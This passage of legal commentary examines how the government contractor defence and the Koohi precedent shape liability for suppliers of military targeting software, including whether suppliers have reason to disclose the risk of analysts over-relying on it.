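In his Hencely dissent, Justice Samuel Alito raised problems that competition would not solve. A contractor worried about a jury's verdict might resist a commander's instructions, officers might have to give evidence about wartime decisions, and lawyers might demand secret documents. Alito was also concerned that a supplier might have to pay the government's share of damages as well as its own, because the government is immune and some states let a victim recover the full amount from one wrongdoer even if another was partly at fault. For the vehicle software, that could mean paying for deaths caused mainly by an army that doubled the pace of work and ignored the supplier's objections.

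These objections are convincing when the military has made a choice. If commanders considered a 30-second pause before each confirmation and rejected it because launchers would escape, a jury is badly placed to overrule them. But if nobody considered the pause, the objections are much less convincing, because there is no military judgement for a jury to second-guess.

Applying the Boyle conditions strictly could even improve requirements. A supplier that raises the problem of over-reliance, discloses its test results and gets the army's decision into the specification has a strong defence. One that leaves over-reliance out of the specification risks liability. That gives companies a financial reason to raise the problem when customers overlook it, but only if the people likely to be harmed can sue. Foreign civilians are the people most likely to die when an analyst mistakes a van for a missile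 carrier, but as long as courts follow Koohi, a supplier has little to fear from lawsuits by their families.
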